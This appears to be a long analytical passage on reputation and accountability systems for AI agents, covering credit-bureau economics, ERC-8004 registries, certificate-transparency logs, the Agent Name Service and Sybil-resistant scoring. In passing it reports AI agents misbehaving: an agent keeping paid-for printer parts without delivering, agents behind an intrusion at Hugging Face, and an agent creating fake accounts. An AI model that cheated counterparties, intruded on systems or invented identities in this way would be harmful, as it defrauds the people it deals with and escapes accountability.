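Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, compared pooled reports with personal experience more directly. They had 144 people, mostly students, trade over 30 rounds in one of three markets. The buyer and seller each started a round with 35 cents. The buyer could send the 35 cents for an item worth 50 cents, which cost the seller 20 cents to supply. If the seller shipped it, both ended up with 50 cents. If the seller kept the money and shipped nothing, the seller ended up with 70 cents and the buyer with none.

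In the first market, buyers never met the same seller twice and knew nothing about the sellers they met. In the second, they also met only strangers, but a computer showed them each seller's full shipping history. In the third, the same buyer and seller traded throughout.

| | Strangers | Strangers with feedback | Fixed partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often buyers bought | 37% | 56% | 83% |
| How often they bought from a seller with no history | 65% | 77% | 93% |

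Feedback multiplied the share of possible trades that went through by 2.8, and fixed partners multiplied it by a further 1.8. Standard game theory had predicted no difference between the feedback and fixed-partner markets, because buyers knew as much about their sellers in both.

Bolton and colleagues attribute the gap to who benefits from trust. In the feedback market, the first buyer from a new seller ended up with 31 cents on average, less than the 35 cents from not buying, while later buyers benefited from the information. With a fixed partner, the first purchase was worth 40 cents. Buyers also trusted honest sellers less after being cheated by someone else. A seller who had shipped the last order got 11 percentage points more purchases than average from buyers whose own last purchase had arrived, but only 2 points more from buyers another seller had cheated.

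A bureau for agents would run into both problems. Each member would rather let another member try a new agent first, so a bureau might have to charge less to members who go first. For the second problem, Bolton and colleagues suggest publishing how often sellers across the whole market ship, so that one bad experience doesn't put a buyer off every seller. The feedback in their experiment was also better than any real bureau's, because the computer recorded every deal truthfully. On eBay, they note, buyers left feedback only about half the time.

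The deterrence formula for local memory gives a rough estimate of what a bureau can deter. At δ = 0.99, the largest gain deterred was $0.99 for a partner met once in 100 deals and $99 for all partners acting together. If a bureau's members account for 60% of an agent's business and refuse to deal with anyone another member has reported, the limit is $59.40. If victims report only half of all offences, the limit falls to about $30, which is still thirty times what the lone partner could deter.

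Delay can do more damage than missing members. If everyone belongs to the bureau but a report takes L deals to reach the others, the agent can cheat on all of those deals, and the largest gain per deal that the bureau can deter is v·δᴸ/(1−δᴸ). The limit is $99 if the news arrives before the next deal, $9.46 if it takes ten deals, and 58 cents if it takes a hundred. Sharif, who has drafted a proposal for trust levels for agents that make payments, notes that an agent could carry out thousands of transactions a minute. An operator who means to stay in business for years is more patient than these figures assume and would still fear a slow bureau, but a nightly update would not deter a swindler who plans to be gone by evening.

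Pooling also helps members detect failures too rare for one party to notice. The hundred shops in the earlier example would together rate the leaking agent at 0.995, almost exactly its true reliability.

Field evidence from lending suggests that the deterrent works if borrowers know about it. *What If borrowers were Informed about Credit Reporting?* describes two randomized experiments in China where warning borrowers that their conduct would go on record cut default rates by 3.7 to 5.9 percentage points. The effect was similar whether the warning came before or after they took the loan, so it seems to have changed how people behaved more than who borrowed. With AI agents, the warning would have to reach whoever decides how carefully to run them.

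The benefits may also come late. After Bosnia introduced a credit registry, de Haas, Millone and Bos found fewer defaults on small loans, especially among new borrowers. But loan officers rejected more applications and made smaller, shorter and more expensive loans. Only borrowers who started borrowing after the registry opened, and then came back for another loan, began to get larger loans at lower rates.

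### Agent scores on offer in 2025 and 2026

Payment and security companies now sell "know your agent" services, named after banks' "know your customer" checks. Most of them deal with identity and permission. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Building the Agentic Economy* describes KYAPay, a digital token that tells a merchant who is behind an agent and how much it may spend, with which merchants and until when. Trulioo, an identity-checking firm, offers a "Digital Agent Passport", and its chief executive told PYMNTS, in *Trulioo Bets on a Digital Agent Passport to Keep Bots Honest*, that identity is the key. The printer-parts agent would have passed a check of this kind.

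Fewer services say they record conduct. Experian, one of the largest consumer credit bureaus, launched Agent Trust in April 2026. It links each agent to a verified person and that person's devices, and Experian says its Agent Registry keeps a changing trust score for each agent "based on behavior and other risk signals". That phrase doesn't make clear whether a shop's complaint would affect the score. Experian also credits its identity and fraud checks with saving clients $15 billion to $19 billion in losses, as The Paypers reported in *Experian adds Akamai to Agent Trust partner ecosystem*. That estimate covers its existing business, so it isn't evidence that the agent scores predict anything.

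AgentScore, a San Francisco start-up, calls itself a credit bureau for the AI economy. According to Agent Community, it grades agents on their past transactions on several blockchains, which are shared public ledgers of payments. AgentScore doesn't need to persuade members to report these payments, since they are already visible. But the ledgers don't record whether the goods arrived, so an agent that is paid promptly for worthless data could look like an excellent trader.

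*SwarmScore* (Stone, 2026) proposes scoring agents partly on how reliably they complete tasks in a web browser. The score would measure competence at least as much as honesty. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit for discussion as a possible internet standard.

theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* (2026) surveys the field and adds several other services. The table combines its account with the companies' own descriptions.

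| Service | Identity and permission | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Lets merchants verify the agent and its authority | Not covered |
| Cloudflare Web Bot Auth | Confirms who sent a request | Deliberately left out |
| KYAPay (Skyfire) | Identity, spending limits, permitted merchants | Not covered |
| Experian Agent Registry | Verified person behind the agent | Score from "behavior and other risk signals" |
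| Nuvei registry | Registers agents | Risk score |
| AgentScore | Mostly anonymous payment accounts | Grade from past blockchain payments |

theCUBE Research complains that the conduct scores are splitting into closed bureaus whose records don't carry over from one to the next, and that an agent's owner can neither inspect nor appeal a score. Its author is promoting a rival scheme, but the first complaint is easy to check against older practice. PERC calls a system "segmented" when reports contain data from only one sector, such as banking or retail, and gives Japan as an example. In a segmented market for agent scores, the printer-parts agent could lose its standing with one payment network and buy the next batch through another.

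None of these descriptions covers the full cycle, in which a member reports a dealing, the bureau matches it to a principal, and the principal can respond. Existing systems look more like fraud scoring, in which a company watches traffic and payments and estimates the risk of the next transaction. That may well catch stolen cards, but it will be less effective against an agent that pays on time and then misuses the customer data it bought, because only the seller finds out, often weeks later.

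Some advisers would leave out the bureau. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, tells each service to check an agent's signature and permission, apply its own spending caps, and send the person behind the agent a receipt for what it did. This is still local memory, but better documented. The receipts would also be useful to a bureau, since a shop could attach one to its report, and a principal who disputed the report would have a copy.

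## One public registry that anyone can read

A new shop has no order history to consult and may not belong to a bureau. A single public registry would still let it look up a purchasing agent before its first sale.

A public registry could also be the strongest deterrent. In the earlier example, the largest theft that the record can deter rises from $59.40 with the bureau to $99 if every relying party checks the registry and believes its records. But if a report appears ten seconds after the theft and the agent makes 1,000 deals a minute, the limit drops to about 23 cents, even before counting the time the victim takes to notice.

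*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) makes a different argument for a shared record. Agents increasingly keep private notes on the data sources, services and tools they use, but Chard argues that it takes many independent observers who corroborate each other to establish whether those resources are trustworthy. Chard's platform, Cairn, lets agents look up the community's opinion of a service before using it and submit a rating with evidence afterwards. It combines the ratings with a version of the beta rule that gives old reports less weight. A closed bureau could also pool reports from many observers, so this argument is stronger against private memory than against bureaus.

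Openness matters more when an agent changes platforms. A sales agent with three years of good reviews on one marketplace has no reputation on the next if the first keeps those reviews private. CryptoSlate reported that Ethereum, the network behind the registry described below, promoted the registry as a way for AI services to "interoperate without gatekeepers".

Openness also lets outsiders check the record. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, downloaded every entry in that registry on three networks and concluded that its scores could not yet serve as a signal of trust. Outsiders would have had a hard time discovering the same about a closed bureau.

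The main weakness of an open record is that people can read it without contributing. A bureau can cut off members that never report, and the judge at the medieval fair heard cases only from merchants who had paid to inquire. A public registry can't deny access to those who don't contribute, so when a shop spends ten minutes reporting a fraud, its competitors benefit even if they never report anything.

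### How ERC-8004 works

ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of agents, went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft five months earlier.

Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers each store and extend by agreed rules, so that no single operator can rewrite old entries. A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger that anyone can run by sending it a transaction. The sender signs the transaction with a secret key, and an address, a string of characters derived from that key, identifies the sender. Sending a transaction costs a small fee, known as gas, but reading the ledger is free.

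ERC-8004 consists of three smart contracts. The *identity registry* numbers agents in the order they register. Each number is a token that its owner can sell or give away. The token points to a file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses of its services. The file can be stored on an ordinary website, because storing long texts on the ledger is expensive.

The *reputation registry* is the conduct record, where clients leave feedback on agents. The *validation registry* is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might redo the job with its own money at stake, check a mathematical proof that the right program ran, or rely on tamper-resistant hardware. The designers wanted security to increase with the risk of the task, from client feedback for ordering a pizza to stronger checks for a medical diagnosis. But Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry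 on the main networks by mid-May 2026, so agents' records there rely on client feedback alone.

The standard's full title is "Trustless Agents". Quicknode, which runs a website for browsing the registries, explains that "trustless" means readers don't have to trust any one company to tell them what is on record. The agent itself may still be unreliable or malicious.

### What one entry contains

Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* lists the parts of a feedback entry.

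| Part | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Agent | The number of the agent under review |
| Client | The address that sent the entry |
| Index | A running count of this client's entries on this agent |
| Value and decimals | A number, and where to put the decimal point |
| Two tags | Words for what the number measures, such as "quality" or "cost" |
| Endpoint | The service that the feedback concerns |
| Link and fingerprint | An optional longer report, with a code that reveals later changes to it |

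For example, a client that measures an agent's uptime at 99.77% enters 9977 with two decimals. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a real entry from 2 May 2026 that gives an agent called Clawdia 95 for "quality". The linked report praises how Clawdia assigns roles to other agents and checks their work, but doesn't describe any particular job.

The client's address comes from the signature on the transaction, so nobody can file a report under someone else's address without the key to it. The operator of a website that displays ERC-8004 entries can't change the originals, whereas a company that hosts reviews in its own database can invent praise or delete complaints.

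### Who may write, and who may take it back

The rule about who may leave feedback changed during drafting. In the first draft, an agent that accepted a task authorised its client to leave feedback. A reply on the public discussion thread *ERC-8004* explained that the agent could not withdraw this permission because it would otherwise have a reason to do so after every bad review. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept the idea and required the agent to sign each authorisation.

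This requirement kept out complaints from strangers, but also from many victims. The shop that lost $400 of printer parts was the seller, so the purchasing agent would have had no reason to authorise it. Nor would the July agents have authorised Hugging Face. The version that went live drops the requirement. Anyone with an address can rate any registered agent, except the agent's own owner and operators, and raters don't have to show that they dealt with the agent.

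Only the client who submitted an entry can revoke it, using a second transaction. They might do so because they rated the wrong agent or because the operator has since resolved their complaint. The entry stays on the ledger, marked as revoked, but no longer counts towards the agent's average. Quicknode also lowers the reliability score of agents with many revoked entries, which seems hard on an agent that clients often mistake for another.

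The agent can't remove a complaint, but anyone can attach a response to it, such as proof of a refund. Unlike the bureau described earlier, the registry has no one to ask the shop to confirm its report, and its entries don't expire. A commenter on the discussion thread asked for a separate dispute registry to deal with unfair reviews.

### A shared record without a shared score

The contract doesn't store an official score for any agent. A relying party that wants one has to supply a list of clients whose feedback should count, and can also choose a tag. The contract then returns the number of matching entries and their plain average, leaving out any that clients have revoked:

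score = sum of the values from the chosen clients / number of those entries.

Suppose a purchasing agent has six entries for "quality". Three brand-new addresses each gave it 100, and three established shops gave it 20, 40 and 90.

| Whose feedback the reader counts | Score |
|---|---|
| All six clients | 75 |
| The three shops | 50 |
| The two dissatisfied shops | 30 |
| The satisfied shop | 90 |

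The drafters let readers choose whose reviews to count because averaging everyone's would encourage agents to invent clients. They expected others to build services that rate the reviewers.

ERC-8004 therefore lets everyone see the same entries but leaves each relying party to decide locally which to believe, much as a shop using the beta rule discounts an adviser it doesn't trust. This removes one cause of the disagreements that Hilbe and colleagues simulated, because no reader has to miss a report that others saw, but readers who trust different clients will still disagree.

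Local judgement also weakens the deterrent. If relying parties who provide 40% of an agent's business ignore the client who complained, the limit falls from $99 to $59.40, the same as for the bureau. They are especially likely to ignore a small shop with a new address. Any filter strict enough to exclude invented clients will probably also exclude many honest newcomers, whom the registry was supposed to help.

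Few shops will want to compile their own lists of trusted clients, so most will presumably use a scoring service. Quicknode averages only values between 0 and 100 under tags it recognises, and gives less weight to addresses with little history. Xiong and colleagues describe another service, Helixa, which calculates its own "Cred Score" instead of using the contract's average. A more recent draft on Ethereum's standards site proposes a web of trust, in which an agent can rely on another agent's judgement of third parties. Scoring services do much the same job as a bureau, but their competitors can use the same entries and point out scores that look wrong.

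### Registers with editors, and directories

In other public records, an editor checks reports before readers see them. Anyone can send a source to Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, but the company adds an incident only after retrieving a source that supports it and copying a sentence from that source word for word. It marks incidents that rest on second-hand evidence as medium confidence and doesn't publish leads it can't verify. Each incident gets a permanent number, like the CVE numbers that security researchers give to software flaws. Enkrypt AI also records whether anyone suffered real consequences, so a researcher's demonstration of what an agent could do doesn't count as harm.

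Editors should catch many of the false complaints that an open registry lets in, but they also leave out most of what a shop would want to know. The July intrusion would qualify because both companies published accounts of it, but nobody publishes an account of $400 of missing printer parts. Visitors can filter the incidents by vendor, type of risk and degree of autonomy, which is more useful for choosing a supplier than for judging an unknown agent at the checkout. One suggestion on the ERC-8004 thread falls between an open registry and an edited one. Anyone could report an incident, but they would have to attach fingerprints of the evidence and might have to put down a deposit to discourage spam.

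Directories are also public, but their purpose is to help people and agents find each other. Singh and colleagues describe how three of them work. The MCP Registry lists servers that give agents access to tools and data. Publishers sign in through GitHub, a site for sharing code, and must prove that they control a web domain before using its name. Operators write their own A2A agent cards and usually put them on their own websites. The NANDA index can also hold signed claims about an agent from third parties. The signature shows who made the claim, and the claim's value depends on whether the reader trusts the signer.

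| Public list | Who writes the entry | What somebody checks first | What it records about conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 reputation registry | Anyone except the agent's owner and operators | Nothing about the dealing | Clients' ratings |
| Agent Incident Registry | Enkrypt AI | A source and a quotation from it | Incidents with a source that editors can check |
| MCP Registry | The publisher | GitHub account, and sometimes a web domain | Nothing |
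| A2A agent card | The agent's operator | Nothing | Nothing |
| NANDA index | The operator and those who sign claims | Signatures | Little beyond what signed claims contain |

Newer directories concentrate on search. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) proposes a common way to search many directories at once, so that a model doesn't have to read the description of every available tool. A search service could take into account who published an agent, its compliance information and how people use it. Usage figures are the closest of these to a record of conduct, but a popular agent may not be honest.

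### What the scores depend on

ERC-8004's scores are useful only if the entries describe real dealings. Clients can attach proof of payment but don't have to. One entry on Quicknode's site gives an agent a perfect 100 for "privacy". Its comment says that audited versions of ERC-8004 inspire more confidence, and doesn't mention any dealing with the agent.

The numbers also have to be comparable. In the examples in SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenue of $560 both go into the registry as 560, although a low number is good for response time and bad for revenue. Choosing a single tag helps only if everyone uses it the same way. The contract accepts a review of 4 whether the client meant 4 out of 5 or 4 out of 100. The drafters deliberately left tags open so that clients could record whatever mattered to them. Xiong and colleagues recommend a public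 list that gives each tag a unit, a range and a direction, and a contract that rejects values outside the range.

Finally, the agent's number has to keep referring to the same agent. The owner can sell the number along with its good record, or keep it and direct clients to a different service. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should link the operator, the service, the model or software version, the agent's permissions and evidence of its past behaviour. Later in the *ERC-8004* thread, a contributor also wants evidence of which code ran. Without such evidence, clients could keep trusting a number after a model swap like those that Kang and colleagues tested.

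One agent can also have several numbers, because each blockchain has its own registries. The agent's file can list all of them, but the contracts don't verify that they belong to the same agent. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes a central registration, and owners would link their other numbers to it by signing with their keys. Some people on the discussion thread would prefer more registries. One asked for separate ones for finance, gaming and other uses, each with its own fees and rules, to avoid a single point of failure. Unless somebody linked them, separate registries would split an agent's record, as the closed bureaus described earlier do.

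Even an agent that keeps one number can lose part of its history. Some companies leave their keys with a custodian, a regulated firm that signs payments for them. One participant in the *ERC-8004* thread warned that proof of these payments builds up under the custodian's key and stays there when the company switches custodians.

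## Certificate transparency, or logs that outsiders can audit

Unlike a blockchain, a transparency log can run on a single company's machines. The company could still tamper with the log, but outsiders could prove it. Web browsers already depend on such logs to monitor the companies that vouch for websites.

### Certificates that nobody ordered

A browser that connects to a bank's website needs to know that it has reached the bank. The site presents a certificate, a signed file that ties its name to a cryptographic key. Companies called certificate authorities sign these files after checking that the applicant controls the name. Browsers trust dozens of authorities, and almost any of them can issue a certificate for any site, so one careless authority puts every site at risk.

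In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates, including one for google.com dated 10 July. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month and cancelled the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and did not disclose the breach. In August somebody used that certificate to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The certificate was discovered at the end of August only because Chrome accepted certificates for Google's own sites from certain authorities alone, and a user in Iran asked on a help forum why the browser was showing a warning. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt in September.

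Google could have spotted the certificate in July if there had been a public list of all certificates. Certificate transparency creates one. Three Google engineers published the first version, RFC 6962, in 2013 through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body. In 2021, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling replaced it with *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), although working logs have mostly kept the older design. They hoped that browsers would eventually refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, and Chrome has done roughly that for new certificates since 2018.

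### From submission to monitoring

A new certificate goes through five steps.

1. The authority sends a near-final version of the certificate to several logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log sends back a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority puts these promises into the finished certificate. A browser that enforces the system rejects a certificate without enough of them.
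4. The log adds the certificate to its list and regularly signs a short summary of the whole list, called a tree head or checkpoint.
5. Monitors download every new entry and look for trouble. Google can search for certificates that name google.com, and the owner of a small site can pay a service to do the same.

The browser doesn't have to wait for the fourth step, because anyone who holds a timestamp signed by the log can later demand proof that the log kept its promise to include the certificate. If the log can't supply that proof, the draft text of the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) treats the failure as evidence that the log is not working correctly.

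A delay of one day is much better than DigiNotar's seven weeks, but it would be far too long for reports about an agent that makes 1,000 deals a minute. The agent could make 1.44 million more deals before a report had to appear.

### A tree of eight entries

The summary in the fourth step comes from a Merkle tree. Suppose a log has eight entries. It computes a fingerprint, or hash, of each one. It then combines adjacent hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes, then two, then one, called the root. Changing even a comma in entry 3 changes its hash and every hash above it, including the root. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same hash.

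An inclusion proof lets a reader check that an entry is in the tree without receiving the other entries. A reader who has entry 3 and the signed root needs three hashes from the log for this check.

| Step | The reader has the hash of | The log supplies the hash of | The reader computes the hash of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Entries 3–4 |
| 2 | Entries 3–4 | Entries 1–2 | Entries 1–4 |
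| 3 | Entries 1–4 | Entries 5–8 | Entries 1–8, the root |

If the result matches the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof needs ten hashes for a log of 1,024 entries and about 30 for a billion. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take less than a kilobyte.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the reader saved the root when the log had six entries and now sees a root for eight. The log supplies one hash each for entries 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. Combining the first two must give the old root. The reader then combines the second and third hashes, and combines the first hash with the result, which must give the new root. If the log had altered or dropped any of the first six entries, it could not find three hashes that pass both tests.

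These checks can detect a change to a single bit. In 2021 one bit flipped, probably because of a hardware fault, in a log run by DigiCert, an American certificate authority. The log's entries no longer matched its signed root, outsiders noticed, and DigiCert had to stop adding certificates to it.

### Two histories of one log

A reader who runs both checks knows that their own view of the log is internally consistent, but other readers may have a different view. A dishonest operator could keep two trees, and show a shop the one that contains its complaint about an agent while showing everybody else the one without it. Both trees would have valid signatures and proofs. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) call this equivocation in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. Another common name is a split-view attack.

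Readers can expose a log that shows different people different versions by comparing the roots they have received, which engineers call gossip. Two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the log, prove the fraud to anyone. If the roots are for different sizes, readers can ask for a consistency proof, which the log can't produce if the versions conflict. The specification *tlog checkpoint* forbids a log from signing two roots that no such proof can connect. Gossip between browsers never became common, partly because a browser that reports which certificates it has seen also reveals which sites its user visits.

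The newer remedy is to use witnesses, which are independent services that store the last checkpoint they received from each log. As *tlog witness* describes, the log sends the witness each new checkpoint with a consistency proof. If the proof is valid, the witness adds its signature and the time. The reader can then check the witnesses' signatures offline.

The number of signatures readers require determines how many witnesses a dishonest log must corrupt. If there are n witnesses and each reader requires k signatures, two separate histories need 2k signatures, so at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both. If readers require three signatures from five witnesses, the log needs to corrupt only one. If they require four, it must corrupt three, but the log also halts when two witnesses are offline. Witnesses don't read the entries, so they would sign a log full of false complaints as readily as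 an accurate one.

transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often run some of these checks and assume that they have verified the whole log. Browsers themselves mostly check the signed promises and leave the rest to others.

### The penalties for Symantec and Entrust

In September 2015, Google found in the public logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Thawte, a brand of Symantec, had issued it. Symantec was then one of the largest certificate authorities. It said employees had been testing its systems, and reported 23 such certificates. Google found more in the logs within a few minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164 for real sites, plus 2,458 for names that nobody had registered.

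Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found more improper certificates in the logs, which led investigators to partner companies that had checked applications for Symantec. Google argued that it could no longer rely on the checks behind at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called that figure misleading and admitted to 127. Chrome and Firefox phased out trust in Symantec's certificates during 2018, after Symantec had sold the business to DigiCert.

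Logs played a smaller part in the Entrust case, where the main evidence was the authority's own writing. Browser makers expect authorities to explain their mistakes on a public bug tracker, and Entrust's explanations over several years included promises that it did not keep. In 2024 it kept issuing certificates that it knew broke a rule, and it was slow to cancel them. Google announced that June that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, followed. Neither company needed proof that a criminal had used one of the faulty certificates.

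The logs helped Google apply the penalty. Chrome rejects an Entrust certificate if its earliest log timestamp is later than 11 November 2024. An authority can write any date on a certificate, but it would need a log operator's help to backdate the timestamp.

In both cases the browser makers could impose the penalty because they control the software most people use to reach websites. Agents do not yet pass through such a gatekeeper. The penalty also fell on the companies that vouched for websites, while the websites themselves only had to buy new certificates. A scammer with a lookalike domain can still get a valid certificate, and the log will list it correctly.

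### What a log could hold about agents

The closest counterpart to a certificate authority is whoever vouches for agents or keeps records on them, such as an identity registry, an auditor or a reporting bureau. A log would make it much harder for such a body to change what it has said about an agent. The table shows four kinds of entry the body could log.

| Entry | Example | Who would look for it |
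|---|---|---|
| Registration | A new purchasing agent under a firm's name | The firm, in case it never authorised the agent |
| Permission change | A spending limit that rises from $100 to $5,000 | A shop and a principal who disagree about whether an order was authorised |
| Revocation | The minute at which an agent lost its authority | A shop that received an order at about that time |
| Incident report | A signed complaint about missing printer parts, or its fingerprint | The principal, and anyone who suspects the bureau of deleting complaints |

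The first three suit the method because somebody can recognise a false entry. Google knows which certificates it ordered, and a firm knows which agents it registered and how much it allowed them to spend. The principal can also quickly find and deny an incident report, but outsiders can't tell whether the report or the denial is true.

A log is still useful for incident reports if the record-keeper might be dishonest. If a large customer paid a bureau to lose a complaint, the shop that filed it could use its receipt to prove the complaint had existed. Logs could also protect evidence. If Hugging Face had publicly logged a fingerprint of its July intrusion files on the first day, outsiders could later have checked whether anyone had edited them since.

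### SCITT, the Agent Name Service and AGNTCY

The IETF has extended certificate transparency to other kinds of statement under the name SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. The architecture, by Birkholz and colleagues, became a proposed internet standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which describes the interface programs would use to interact with such a log, was still a draft in May 2026.

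SCITT was designed with software suppliers in mind, but the method would also work for complaints about agents. The shop would sign a statement naming itself as the issuer and the purchasing agent as the subject. If the details were sensitive, it could submit only a fingerprint of them. The log would check the signature, apply its admission rules, add the statement and return a receipt. If the parcel turned up later, the shop could add a second statement to supersede the first, and both would stay in the log.

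The operator of a SCITT log decides whose signatures to accept, but it has to record its admission rules in the log itself, so auditors could see if it changed the rules to exclude small shops. Issuers may contradict each other, and Birkholz and colleagues let relying parties decide whom to believe, as ERC-8004 does.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is the most developed attempt to apply such a log to agents. The April draft *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and requires its logs to follow the SCITT model. Every agent has a name made from a web domain and a version number, such as version 1.5.0 of support.example.com. The operator proves to a registration authority that it controls the domain. The authority then arranges certificates for the agent and sends a signed record to the log, which should add it within about half a second. Later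 entries record renewals, revocations and new versions.

Relying parties can choose how much to check. The lowest tier, "Bronze", checks only the agent's ordinary web certificate. "Silver" also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in the domain name system, the internet's address book, and "Gold" also checks the log. A shop might accept Bronze for a $4 order but require Gold for a $4,000 one.

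ANS requires a new version number and a new registration for each change to an agent's software. Courtney and colleagues open with the example of a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. The log would not reveal that update, because it records the version an operator declares, not the code that runs. They list proof of the running code as future work.

The design handles a change of operator better. A scoring service can collect reports under an agent's domain, so a good or bad history carries over to each new version. If a different operator registers an agent under the same domain, the registration authority must revoke the earlier registration and log the revocation, which shows scoring services when to stop relying on the old record.

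If one company runs both the registration authority and the log, it could forge registrations with no independent check. Courtney and colleagues propose publishing the log's root on a separate shared ledger, so that the company can't backdate or rewrite entries unnoticed. HOL's *HCS-27 Standard* defines the format for publishing the root and gives five minutes as an example interval. It doesn't cover disputes over registrations. These checks wouldn't catch a forged registration that the company logged promptly, so the firm whose name was used would have to notice the forgery itself.

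ANS became a project of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software, on 10 November 2026. The Linux Foundation calls the specification "formalized" and counts eleven supporting organisations, but Agent Name Service's home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still describes the documents as drafts. *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* (Rudra, 2026) adds that the drafts sent to the IETF have no formal standing there. ANS is already in use on a small scale. Every agent in GoDaddy's own registry has a log entry, according to the company's *Discover Verified*.

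It also has rivals. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, a German newsletter article from September, describes about half a dozen proposals for naming or finding agents through the domain name system. The IETF held a special session on the subject in July but had not yet formed a working group. One rival, DNSid, is meant to keep an agent traceable to a responsible party even after the agent's domain changes owner.

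AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project, runs a directory where agents can find each other. Singh and colleagues explain that the directory names each record by a hash of its contents, so nobody can alter a record without changing its name. Publishers sign their records through Sigstore, a service for signing software that keeps a public log of signatures. The records describe an agent's skills, the models and tools it needs, and its costs. By November 2026 the directory could also verify ANS identities. This gives a shop two ways to confirm who published an agent, but no reports from anyone who has dealt with it.

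### What a valid proof leaves open

Birkholz and colleagues write that a log entry proves only that its issuer made the statement. The issuer may be wrong or lying, and may submit some statements and withhold others.

Omission matters less for certificates because browsers reject a certificate that the authority hasn't logged, so a website needs its entry. Registrations could work the same way if shops turned away agents without a receipt. Complaints lack this protection because the agent would benefit if a complaint went missing, and the shop may not bother to file it.

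One remedy would be to log each order before anyone knows how it will turn out. If shops accepted only orders with a receipt from the log, an agent's operator couldn't later hide the order, and an order with no recorded payment or delivery would stand out. But the log would then contain the agent's complete trading history, which many principals would not want to publish even as fingerprints.

An inclusion proof also can't establish that an agent has a clean record, because it shows only that one entry is in the log. Some newer data structures can prove that an entry is absent, but SCITT doesn't require them. With an ordinary log, a shop has to read every entry or trust a search service that could leave some out. A receipt can also be out of date. One from March will still pass an offline check in July even if the agent's registration ended in June, so a careful shop has to ask for the latest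 entry as well.

Logs of this kind don't score agents. Courtney and colleagues leave scoring to competing "Trust Index" providers, which would combine the log with audits, transaction records, settlement rates and dispute flags. Those providers would have to get evidence of conduct from other sources, because the ANS log records only registrations and changes to them.

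## Whether false reports can be kept out

Every design for a conduct record except pure local memory relies on reports from other parties, some of whom will lie. An operator can praise its own agent under other names, and a competitor can accuse the agent of thefts that never happened. Either lie is more convincing with more witnesses, and witnesses are easy to invent online. Computer scientists call these invented witnesses Sybil identities, meaning multiple identities secretly controlled by one party. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported a case of an AI agent making fake accounts.

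Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a network can't rule out Sybil identities, where one participant poses as many, unless a central authority vouches for its members. The only exceptions require all participants to have similar resources and to prove it at the same time. For example, a network could give every member a hard puzzle at noon, but a company with a thousand servers could then pass as a thousand members.

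*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that certification by an authority is the remedy researchers cite most often. It works only if the authority gives each participant exactly one identity. For AI agents, the authority would presumably have to issue one identity per principal rather than per agent, since one principal can run any number of agents.

A reporting bureau can keep out false reports among its own members because it knows which companies have joined. A company that wanted to join twice would have to set up a second business. ERC-8004 has no authority that keeps track of who has joined, and anyone can create as many addresses as they like.

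### Copying the whole network

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that, without an authority, no symmetric formula can make fake witnesses useless. A formula is symmetric if the scores it produces depend only on the pattern of reports, so that, as Traupman explains, relabelling the parties leaves their scores unchanged. The plain average of everybody's ratings is one example.

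Suppose a market has 50 parties, and one agent has the top score because many well-regarded shops praise it. An attacker creates 50 fake parties and has them file the same reports about each other as the real ones did. The record now contains two identical networks, and the attacker owns one of them. A symmetric formula therefore has to give the fake top agent the same score as the real one.

A score can resist this attack if it starts from a party that the reader already trusts. Suppose a shop trusts two suppliers, who trust other firms in turn. An agent's score is the amount of trust that can flow to it from the shop along these links. No link leads into the copied network, so everyone in it scores zero. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which such scores are safe from Sybil identities. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021)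 sets stricter conditions for networks whose members do work for each other, so starting from a trusted party isn't always enough.

This is a strong argument for local judgement. Two shops that trust different suppliers will get different scores for the same agent, so no registry can publish one number that suits both. The beta rule is safe for a similar reason, because strangers' advice doesn't count under it, however many of them give it. A public registry can still store the reports if each reader works out its own score, as ERC-8004 allows. But a new shop, which needs the registry most, doesn't trust anyone yet and so has no basis for working out a score.

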